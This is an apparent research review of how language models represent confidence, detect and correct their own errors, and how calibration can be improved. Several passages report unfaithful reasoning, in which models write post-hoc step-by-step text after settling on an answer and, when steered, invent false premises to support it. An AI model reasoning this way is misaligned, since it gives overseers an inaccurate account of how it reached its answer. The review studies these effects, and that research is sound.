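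Interventions on the activations gave similar results. In a Llama model, a probe could detect whether the model had judged the proposal to be valid, but steering along the probe's direction left the final answer practically unchanged. In a Gemma model, steering along the corresponding direction did affect the answer, so the judgment and the answer are not separate in every model. Kawada and Kellis also report that when they intervened to change a model's answer, the verdict it stated afterwards could change to match. In such cases, the verdict can't serve as an independent check on the answer.

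Kumaran's results do not have quite this problem, because the model rated its confidence in a run that contained no decision to commit. The rating could still be higher simply because the model had given the answer, an effect that the overconfidence circuit traced by Zhao and colleagues seems to produce. Kumaran's models also read nearly the same text when they rated an answer and when they later decided whether to keep it, so the two tasks were similar. In the experiments by Kawada and Kellis, judging a proposal and using it were different tasks, and the agreement between them disappeared. A stated confidence may therefore predict fairly well whether a model will stand by an answer when asked to review it, but much less well whether it will use that answer in the middle of other work.

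## Can a model notice its own error, and does reasoning help?

A model's rejection of its own answer on review is a better test of the first-order and second-order accounts than a confidence rating. A first-order system that always outputs its top-scoring answer can give that answer low confidence, but it cannot score a different one higher.

### Checking and revising trivia answers

The most detailed test is in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, by the Google DeepMind team that found confidence information at the post-answer position. Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning and stated its confidence. In a second run, it was given each question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to verify the answer by writing "Y" or "N". Finally, with its verdict added to the input, it answered the question again.

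Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. In the two-option model described earlier, a system that checked its choice against a noisy copy of the same evidence would be mistaken in most of its rejections. Gemma did far better, though on open questions even a first-order system can detect that its best guess is weak. Revision raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

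The team then looked for what predicts the verdicts and revisions, and the table gives the AUROCs. The combined column uses answer probability, stated confidence and other observable facts, such as whether the first answer was right or how strongly the model preferred "Y" to "N".

| What to predict | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Combined | Activations at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
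| Verdict, all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether a wrong answer changes | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Answer probability barely distinguishes the errors that Gemma catches from those it misses. This rules out the simplest first-order account of the verdicts, in which they are based on answer probability, because Gemma would then catch the least probable errors. Activations at the line break, which comes before the request to verify, predict the verdict almost perfectly. As with decisions to commit, this mainly shows that the verdict is mostly settled by then, and is weaker evidence of an independent evaluation.

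The last row matters most for the second-order account. The model changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third became right. Nothing in the model's outputs predicted which ones, but its activations did, though only slightly better than chance. The result was a little stronger in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.68 for the activations, against 0.58 for the outputs). It was much stronger, at 0.86, when Gemma classified whether one sentence follows from another, but that task has only three possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one leaves only two to choose from. The team concludes that the evaluation draws independently on the model's knowledge.

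A simpler explanation is that the model sometimes gives the right answer a fairly high probability even when it chooses a wrong one. An error is much easier to correct when the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4 and the right answer 0.35 than when the right answer has almost no probability. The activations could reflect this difference without containing any evaluation of the chosen answer. The team did control for P(IK), which they measured as the share of 20 sampled answers that were right, and adding the probe still raised the AUROC for predicting whether the final answer was right from 0.915 to 0.934. But this analysis seems to have covered all the answers, not just the 856 errors that were changed, and most of the answers were right from the start and never changed.

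In another experiment, Gemma judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o, under the label "the candidate's answer". It accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question. Under the same label, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. A first-order account predicts such a preference for the model's own answers, as with the overconfidence circuit. The probe predicted well (0.81 to 0.86) which of GPT-4o's wrong answers Gemma would replace with the right one. However, Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly, so the probe may largely be predicting whether Gemma can answer the question correctly.

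### Restoring and removing the evidence of an error

To test whether the line break influences the verdict, the team hid the answer and restored one position at a time, as it had for stated confidence. It measured d′, which is zero when a model rejects right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the model separates them better. Hiding the answer reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered 74% of the loss, and restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of it. Restoring the token after the line break again recovered nothing.

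Removing only the line break's information had no effect. Removing the last answer token's information at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and removing both lowered it to 0.31. The line break therefore holds enough information to support error detection, but the last answer token holds much of the same information, and at some layers the model can lose either copy and still detect errors.

Hiding the answer reduced Qwen's d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. Qwen can't evaluate an answer it can't see, so much of its apparent error detection must come from the question alone. The team suggests that the question tokens carry information about difficulty. Using that information to predict errors is closer to P(IK) than to noticing a mistake.

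### A second look without a dedicated evaluator

None of these results requires a part of the network that specialises in checking answers. A finished answer is new input, and it may lead the model to recall facts that the question alone did not bring up. For example, a model might respond to "Name a politician who was born in New York City" with "Hillary Clinton". To answer, the model has to recall a person from a city. Once the name is in the text, it can recall her birthplace, Chicago, which contradicts the answer. This check would be ordinary recall, but it would also be second-order in the sense that matters for catching errors, because it uses evidence that the model did not use to choose the answer.

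The probe results fit this explanation. A probe that the team trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted Gemma's verdicts on GPT-4o's clearly wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. Gemma seems to judge how well an answer fits a question, whoever wrote the answer. To show that a dedicated evaluator exists, an experiment would have to disable some components and make the verdicts worse while leaving recall of the relevant facts intact. The team intervened on whole positions, which can't separate evaluation from recall.

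The first prompt forbade any reasoning, but the revised answers often contained some, so part of the 3.7-percentage-point gain in accuracy may come from these longer replies. The study has no comparison in which Gemma answers a second time at length without first giving a verdict.

### Errors that models could refute but leave standing

The question about New York politicians comes from *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025), which studied what models do when nobody asks them to check their answers. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and kept only those that the model contradicted when asked about the facts separately, such as where the politician was born. They then presented each wrong answer as the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The best model took back only 25% of its wrong answers about people's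 birthplaces and professions. When the questions asked for a child of a given parent, the three models took back between 1.5% and 15%.

Yang and Jia trained truth probes on other sets of questions and applied them just after the answer. The probes gave high scores to wrong answers that the model later kept, and low scores to answers it later retracted, including right ones. The signal therefore followed the model's own judgment of the answer more than the truth, as Lu also found. This is evidence against an automatic evaluator with full access to the model's knowledge, because the model had the fact that refuted its answer, but reading the answer did not make it use that fact.

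Steering with this signal towards disbelief at the last answer token made the models take back over 70% of all answers, right and wrong, and steering towards belief reduced retractions to almost none. Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the biographical questions. When Yang and Jia added "is" after the answer to force the model to continue, it took back 57% of its wrong answers instead of about 25%, and 83% of its retractions were justified. A sentence about a politician soon mentions a birthplace or a profession, which may have exposed the error. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about parents and children.

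Who appears to have written the error also matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models identical errors either in the user's message or as the start of the model's own reply. The easiest errors were of the kind "1 + 1 is 3". In the user's message, models corrected 91% of these, 88% of errors in school mathematics problems and 62% of errors in harder ones. In their own replies, they corrected 50%, 18% and 20%. Tsui defines the blind spot as

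blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in own reply / share corrected in user's message)

and reports an average of 64.5%.

Tsui inserted these errors, so the models had not chosen them. Even a first-order system could notice that "3" is not what it would have answered, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the main problem. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the three rates to 96%, 80% and 50%, and cut the average blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a writer correcting a mistake halfway through. In ordinary collections of such examples, at most about 10% of responses had a sentence opening with a word like "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median response had 30 such openings in one and 170 in the other, and reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. But every answer in the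 benchmark was wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

### Is the answer still open while the model reasons?

If continuing to write can bring up evidence against an answer, a model that reasons step by step should have many chances to catch a mistake. But on simple questions, the reasoning may only support an answer the model has already chosen. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before its reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question.

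The probes had AUROCs of 0.99 or higher when the question was whether a sentence contained an anachronism or whether an action was socially acceptable. On logic puzzles, where reasoning generally helped most, their AUROCs were only 0.69 to 0.88. For example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the puzzles from 65% to 90%, but left its accuracy on anachronisms at about 88%. That model's anachronism probe predicted the final answer, right or wrong, with an AUROC of 0.999. It must therefore have predicted nearly all the mistakes too, so the reasoning almost never caught one.

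A model may still change an answer that a probe can predict. For questions the models had answered correctly, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they instead inserted a subtly wrong argument, 52 to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed. So the models could abandon an early answer if the text contradicted it, but the reasoning they wrote themselves seldom contradicted it.

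Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction while they reasoned. This often changed the answer, and the models sometimes produced false premises to support the new one, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". The steering continued while the models wrote their answers, so it may have acted partly by influencing the choice of answer token directly, and not only by changing an early commitment. In GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason, the probes were considerably weaker on everything except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. The team suggests that such models determine more of their answers while reasoning.

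Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when nine models committed to an answer internally with when they wrote it down. Three of the models had been trained by DeepSeek on the output of its reasoning model R1. After each step, the researchers used the logit lens to check whether the right answer had a probability above 0.3, and also checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches their detectors flagged, 58% were steps in which the probability hardly changed. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy practically unchanged, and cutting the reasoning off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

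Li and colleagues conclude that models often go on writing plausible reasoning after they have settled on an answer. The interventions do suggest that much of this text is unnecessary. But in 85% of these cases, their detector for early commitment had not fired. The detector requires the probability to lock onto the answer at least two steps before the text states it. The 58% therefore doesn't mean that models usually decide early. The measure also follows only the right answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer at once and defends it to the end, the right answer never becomes probable and never appears in the text, so the steps count as agreement. One would need to examine those cases to learn whether reasoning catches mistakes.

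### How many wrong forecasts does reasoning correct?

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reasoning on models that the company Eternis had trained to predict events from news articles. The study inserted an empty reasoning block to make the larger model (32 billion parameters) answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one the model usually gave after reasoning. The two matched on 67% of the test questions. The stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led back to the same wrong answer in 72%.

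In the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, probes at the end of the prompt already predicted whether the forecast would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For their main comparison, Sarfati and colleagues chose a probe that read activations late in the reasoning, but it ranked the forecasts no better. The model's stated confidence ranked them no better either, and it was less well calibrated than the late probe (an ECE of 0.09, against 0.04).

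The early signal may not be an assessment of the model's own answer, because a probe could do well by detecting whether the articles in the prompt contain a good candidate. The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. Similarly, a relevant Wikipedia article raised P(IK) in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues.

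Forecasting is also an unfavourable test of reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the model's candidates, and rereading cannot supply a fact about the future that is in neither the articles nor the model's memory. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, and each step can produce a conclusion the model did not have before. This may explain why reasoning improved accuracy so much more on the puzzles.

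### What models do with doubt once it is written

Doubt that appears in a model's reasoning can change what the model does next, whether or not the doubt is justified. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let each of nine open reasoning models reason about a question almost to the end, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then continued, and could either answer the question itself or call a tool, such as a search for evidence.

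Replacing confidence with doubt increased tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The increase ranged from about 1 to 67 points across the nine models and two sets of questions. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it ranged from 53 to 70 points. Saxena and Upadhyay then checked whether the changed decisions were better, meaning that the model now called the tool on a question it got wrong unaided, or answered without the tool on a question it got right unaided. A median of 42% of the changed decisions were better, only 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on questions at random.

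The inserted sentence was the same for every question, so it contained no information about which answers were wrong. To respond well, a model would have had to follow the sentence only when its own evidence agreed. The models had a little evidence of their own, since without an inserted sentence they called the tool more often on questions they got wrong unaided than on questions they got right, by a median of 5.6 points. But they mostly followed the sentence whether or not that evidence agreed.

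In *Nudgeability* the experimenters supplied the doubt. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models express doubt at the right moment themselves. Four models not specially trained to reason solved mathematics problems. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in the step and another for whether the solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5, which could see a correct solution but not the percentages, located the first mistake in each attempt. Theron analysed 2,017 flawed solutions to problems that the same model also solved on other attempts.

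At their first mistake, the models' average stated confidence that they were on track was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its mistakes, compared with 4.1% of correct steps at the same position in a solution. The other models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of their mistakes. Among steps at the same position, stated confidence distinguished sound from flawed work with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance. The models' activations may contain a better signal, and these results don't show how models trained to reason would do.

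Theron then replaced the percentages at the mistake and let the model continue. With 10% instead of 95%, the share of mistakes the models recovered from rose by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. But when Theron inserted the same low figure after a correct step, models abandoned sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points. Written doubt can therefore lead a model to correct a mistake, but it helps only at the flawed step, and the models' own percentages almost never marked that step.

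## Can calibration be improved without changing the answers?

Engineers can improve a model's calibration without changing any of its answers, and the standard method needs only one number. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a temperature τ before the softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

A τ of 2, for example, halves the logits. As with the four options earlier, this changes the probabilities but not their order, so a model that always outputs its top-scoring token keeps the same answers and accuracy. To choose τ, engineers find the value that gives the lowest loss on questions with known answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the ECE of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 10.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

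Temperature scaling does much less to separate right answers from wrong ones than to improve calibration. With two options, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/τ)), which rises with the gap between the logits at any temperature τ. The answers therefore keep their ranking, and the AUROC stays the same. With more options, the ranking can shift a little. Suppose the top answer to one question has a single serious rival, one logit point behind, and the top answer to another has three rivals, each 2.2 points behind. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.75 at τ = 1, but 0.62 and 0.50 at τ = 2, which reverses their ranking. The reversal depends only on the number of rivals and how close their logits are to the top answer's, and τ adds no evidence about which answer is right.

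To lower confidence only on mistakes, engineers would need a separate confidence stage that receives evidence about whether the answer is right. Entropy neurons act somewhat like a temperature that varies from question to question, but nobody has shown that they respond to mistakes.

### Why base models start out calibrated

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The first stage tends to produce good calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, ICLR 2026) explains why this calibration extends from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. The paper measures confidence by having the model answer the same question many times. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and the confidence in Paris is the share of samples that mean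 Paris.

The theory connects calibration to the training loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9 on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 70% of the time. If we count only "right" and "wrong", its average loss is 0.76, and lowering the probability to 0.7 would reduce the loss to 0.61. Training should produce this improvement, since it is easy to make. But the model has to adjust the probability as it writes, so it must be able to predict, before it answers, how its probability will be divided among the possible meanings.

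Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated wherever they can easily make this prediction, and their question-answering experiments supported this. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies or on people's preferences, systematically broke the calibration. Step-by-step reasoning also broke it, probably because the model can't predict its final answer before it has reasoned.

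On this theory, a model's confidence in an answer is just how often it would give that answer, and the training that shapes the answers also calibrates the confidence. Good calibration therefore doesn't require a separate evaluation of the answer, which fits a first-order account.

Training that rewards only right answers can make a model both more accurate and more overconfident. Suppose one of two answers has a 70% chance of being right and the model gives it with probability *q*. The expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 1. The loss for predicting text, in contrast, is lowest when *q* is 0.7, the answer's chance of being right.

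### Does the damage lie in the output or in earlier layers?

Luo and colleagues used the logit lens to compare each layer's predictions in base models and their further trained versions. On MMLU questions where the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer, their predictions stayed similar through the layers, but the further trained version ended up more confident. Luo and colleagues call this *confidence drift*. Where the final answers differed, the predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer, which they call *process drift*.

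Some of this contrast follows from how the questions were sorted. Two models that end with different answers must diverge somewhere, so only where they diverge and how sharply are informative. The logit lens may also be inaccurate at earlier layers, as in the layer studies of calibration.

Their method, Dual-Align, uses the base model to choose a temperature without any marked answers. It minimises

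loss = (1 − *w*) × confidence mismatch + *w* × process mismatch

where *w* is larger the more sharply the two models split. The confidence mismatch compares their final probabilities. The process mismatch compares how evenly the support for each model's answer is spread over the layers after the split.

Dual-Align reduced Llama's ECE from 10.8 to 2.9 percentage points. Using only the confidence mismatch reduced it to 10.3, and using only the process mismatch reduced it to 6.1. For Gemma 3 27B, the full method reduced ECE from 23.8 to 5.2, the same ECE as with a temperature chosen using labeled answers. Accuracy stayed the same because Dual-Align changes only the temperature, τ.

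For the same reason, the method leaves the intermediate layers unrepaired, and any answer that changed during the further training stays changed. It uses those layers only to choose one number, which it applies to every question. Finding the layer of the split for each question also seems to matter little. In a separate comparison, measuring from three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 2.8, against 2.4 for the full method, a difference within the variation between runs.

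### Calibration-aware reinforcement learning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its answer token may contain almost no information about whether the answer is right. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95 to nearly 100% of the responses.

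They then swapped in the reasoning from another question in the same dataset that had led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the answer token mostly copies it. The uncertainty could still show up in how often different attempts reach different conclusions, which the sampling measure of Nakkiran and colleagues would detect.

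Ordinary reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely, so it can't easily produce calibrated answer tokens if hardly any sampled response contains one. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore kept it for the reasoning tokens but trained the answer token separately. They trained the answer's probability towards 1 when it was right, and the probabilities of all the options towards an equal split when it was wrong.

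The table shows accuracy and ECE, both in percent, for the 4-billion-parameter model. Training used 500 CommonsenseQA examples for the two question sets and 500 OpenAI Moderation examples for the two sets where the model judges whether a prompt is safe.

| Test set | Original model | Supervised training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Calibration-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
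| OpenBookQA | 88.4 / 10.7 | 89.8 / 4.8 | 92.8 / 6.7 | 93.7 / 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 89.6 / 7.1 |
| XSTest | 80.9 / 18.2 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 87.6 / 8.9 |

The new version had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary reinforcement learning on all four datasets. Its accuracy was within a point on three of them but 2.7 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Even where accuracy was similar, individual answers may have changed, because each version was trained separately and wrote its own reasoning.

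The supervised models answered without reasoning first, so part of their better calibration may come from avoiding the copying step rather than from the training method.

The new method also builds in some overconfidence. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and there are *K* options, the training targets average out to a confidence of *p* + (1 − *p*)/*K*. With two options, a 70% chance of being right should produce a confidence of 85%. At the 89.6% accuracy on OpenAI Moderation, this alone would give an ECE of about 5 points, a large part of the remaining 7.1. The study reports no AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the new confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

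### Training the stated confidence

A model can instead learn to state a better number after it has answered. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama 3 8B with a reward that depends on the stated confidence *p*. It is 2*p* − *p*² when the answer is right and −*p*² when it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the expected reward is

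*q*(2*p* − *p*²) + (1 − *q*)(−*p*²) = 2*pq* − *p*²

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average by stating 0.7, but only 0.45 by stating 0.9.

In the main before-and-after test, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The average stated confidence dropped from 0.87 to 0.40. Lowering every number could improve calibration by itself, but the confidence also became more informative. Its correlation with the model's accuracy on each question over repeated attempts rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

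In a separate comparison on five sets of factual questions, temperature scaling of the original stated confidences lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.185 and left the share of exactly correct answers at 24.5%. The new training lowered the ECE to 0.036 and raised that share to 27.4%. Two methods that trained the model on examples of suitable confidence values reduced the share to 21.1% and 22.4%.

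So accuracy changed, which means some of the model's answers must have changed too. The reward doesn't keep accuracy fixed. When the stated confidence is ideal, the expected reward is *q*², so the model can increase its reward by being right more often.

Guo and colleagues argue that the training mainly sharpened a late step that turns an existing signal into a number. Per token, training changed the output probabilities far more at the digit of the stated confidence than in the reasoning, and it left the overall geometry of the activations at that digit nearly the same in every layer. Replacing the activations at the digit barely changed the output, while replacing activations at random points in the reasoning had larger effects. They take this as a sign that the confidence draws on information spread over the reasoning, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

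An existing signal is plausible, because Miao and Ungar also got well-calibrated numbers by steering a model towards a probe's estimate of its accuracy. But two models can have similar overall geometry and still differ slightly in an important direction, and the retrained model also reasons somewhat differently. A cleaner test would have the original and retrained models rate the same set of answers. If the retrained model's ratings were much better, the improvement would have to come from the rating rather than the answers.

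The team also trained a version that writes a marker for uncertainty during its reasoning. The reward was highest for a right answer without the marker and lowest for a wrong answer without it. Average accuracy over six sets of factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of this gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses with a final answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%. Based on the published averages, the marker appeared in about 82% of wrong responses after training, up from 46%, and in about 36% of right ones, up from 3%. This training did change the geometry of the activations in the late layers, so teaching a model to express doubt in a new way may take more than adjusting an existing step.

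### A predictor that leaves the answers alone

A predictor outside the model can estimate confidence without changing the model's answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* finds that probes are most accurate in the middle layers and uses them to train such a predictor. First, a probe learns to predict correctness from activations recorded after the model has answered. A second predictor then learns to reproduce the probe's estimates using only activations from before the answer. Its training minimises Σ(ĉ − *t*)², where ĉ is the second predictor's estimate and *t* is the probe's.

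Compared with a probe trained directly on the earlier activations, this raised the average AUROC across five open models from 0.70 to 0.73 on factual questions, from 0.63 to 0.70 on logic and from 0.63 to 0.65 on mathematics. The ECE on factual questions fell from 0.16 to 0.13. Probes that read the activations after the answer still did better, with AUROCs of 0.76, 0.72 and 0.67. The models' accuracy did not change, because the predictors only read the models' activations.

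The distilled predictor and the directly trained probe both use activations from before the answer, so the gain can't come from access to the finished answer. It probably comes from better training targets. An estimate of 0.6 gives more information about a question than "right" or "wrong", which can depend on luck. The study also reports that the method beats ordinary probes with only 25 training examples. But the probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full training set, so the comparison is uneven. The method worked much worse when transferred to a new kind of task, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

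### Self-knowledge or familiarity with the topic?

An experiment on ten open models suggests why such predictors transfer badly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. The retrained models could no longer answer questions, so the original models supplied the answers and accuracy could not change. The correlation between confidence and this probability was 0.04 for the original models' stated confidence and 0.73 for the retrained models' predictions.

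The team then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. It compared the probability of the correct option with *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated the answer distribution is:

consistency = 1 − H / log *M*

where H is the entropy and *M* the number of options. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 even though the correct option has a probability of only 0.01.

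On medical questions from topics left out of the training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with the probability of the correct option. It was therefore high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. It also never fell below 25%, the chance level with four options. We would expect this from a first-order signal, which can't fall below chance for the model's favourite answer.

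On arithmetic, the result was the reverse. Confidence had a correlation of 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with the probability of the correct option. The arithmetic test problems were close to the training problems, and their difficulty fell between the levels used in training. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence went back to following consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tended to follow consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

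Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own beliefs. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge that an observer might gain by watching how the model does on each topic. Neither signal provides a general way to detect confident mistakes. Consistency carries over to new subjects but doesn't distinguish firmly held falsehoods from firmly held truths. Accuracy tracking can identify confident mistakes, but only on familiar kinds of question.

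When the team placed the probe in the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. So well before the model computes its final logits, it can represent how concentrated its answers will be. This could partly explain why middle-layer probes succeeded in other studies. Consistency predicts correctness fairly well in a competent model, so a probe could reach a respectable AUROC by tracking consistency alone.

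### Removing attention heads behind confident errors

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, switch off attention heads they hold responsible for confident errors, whereas all the methods above rescale the confidence, retrain the model or add a predictor. Their method, CoCHI, sorts a small set of answers by whether they are right and whether their probability is at least 0.5. It then learns how far it can turn down each head while the model still gives the same answers. This identifies heads that support the confident errors and heads that don't support the confident right answers. CoCHI ranks both kinds together and switches off the top eight or ten, depending on the model, for every question.

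The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature scaling keeps every top answer, so the model's accuracy with it is the same as its original accuracy.

| Test set | Original accuracy | Accuracy with heads off | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.1% | 61.2% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5% | 57.7% | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| OpenBookQA | 68.3% | 67.0% | 0.062 | 0.052 |
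| MedQA-USMLE | 73.6% | 73.1% | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| SciQ | 87.9% | 90.2% | 0.035 | 0.033 |

The intervention therefore changes both the confidence and some of the answers. Accuracy on SciQ rose by 2.3 points, so at least 2.3% of the answers changed, and the true share could be much larger if some right answers became wrong. Ren and colleagues don't count the changed answers. They chose the number of heads that gave the lowest ECE without lowering accuracy by more than 1%, which partly explains why accuracy stayed roughly steady. Accuracy also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points on MMLU.

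The selection procedure also doesn't separate heads that raise confidence from heads that choose the answer. It counts a head as supporting a confident error if the model needs that head to reproduce the wrong answer, which could be true of any head that helps the model answer at all. When the team switched off all the heads in this group, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But accuracy fell to 21% when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The drop may therefore come from removing so many heads, so it doesn't show that confident errors and right answers depend on the same ones.

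The team also separately examined right answers with low confidence and wrong answers with high confidence, and reports that confidence became better aligned in both groups. Almost any disturbance could have this effect, because confidence tends to rise for answers picked for unusually low confidence and fall for those picked for unusually high confidence. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues traced is a better candidate for a separate control, since weakening it lowers the confidence a model states after it has already written its answer.

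## Can one tell from the inside that a model is guessing?

Suppose someone asks a language model when an obscure poet was born, and it wrongly answers "1871". Whether anything inside the model could have revealed the mistake depends on how the mistake arose. In an *open guess*, the model spreads its probability over several answers, such as 0.3 for 1871, 0.25 for 1873 and the rest over other years. In a *hidden guess*, it gives 1871 a probability of 0.95, but its activations contain a pattern that usually accompanies wrong answers. In an *unmarked error*, it gives 1871 the same high probability, and its activations look the same as when it recalls a correct date, perhaps because its training texts gave the wrong year. *HACK* sorts false answers in a related way, by whether the model has the knowledge it needs and how certain it is.

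One can detect an open guess from the answer probability or from *semantic entropy*. To compute semantic entropy, one samples many answers, groups those with the same meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. Neither measure can detect a hidden guess, because the model would say 1871 nearly every time. Detecting a hidden guess requires a method that reads the activations, such as a probe.

None of these detectors can catch an unmarked error, where the model's activations are of the same kind as when it answers correctly. Any score computed from the activations will be about the same for right and wrong answers, so no cut-off can separate them. The activations do differ a little from question to question, so someone with an answer key could list the ones that went with errors, but the list wouldn't help with new questions. A detector could also learn that the model does badly on poets'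 birthdays, but it would then flag the right dates as often as the wrong ones. Catching the error itself requires information from outside the model, such as a search or a second model that learned the correct date.

### Errors that show in the activations

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that guesses can be detected inside a model. They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely and located the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe on the last of these tokens in Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best measure based on logits. A probe at the end of the question, where P(IK) probes are applied, had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA. A probe on the token just after the answer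 did about as well as one on the last answer token, which fits the later findings about the post-answer position.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, the probe's choices were sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those made by the usual methods. The size of this gain is partly due to how they grouped the questions, since taking the most common answer is bound to fail on questions chosen because that answer is wrong. But the probe also raised accuracy over all the questions, so the activations contained some information that the sampling did not use.

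In *LLM Microscope* (2025), Liu, Jain and colleagues used activations at the first output token to predict whether six models' answers were right, with about 75% accuracy. Llama 3 8B answered 70% of the trivia questions in the test correctly, so always predicting "right" would be 70% accurate, and using the activations raised this only to 76%. For Qwen 2.5 7B the gain was much larger, from 57% to 78%.

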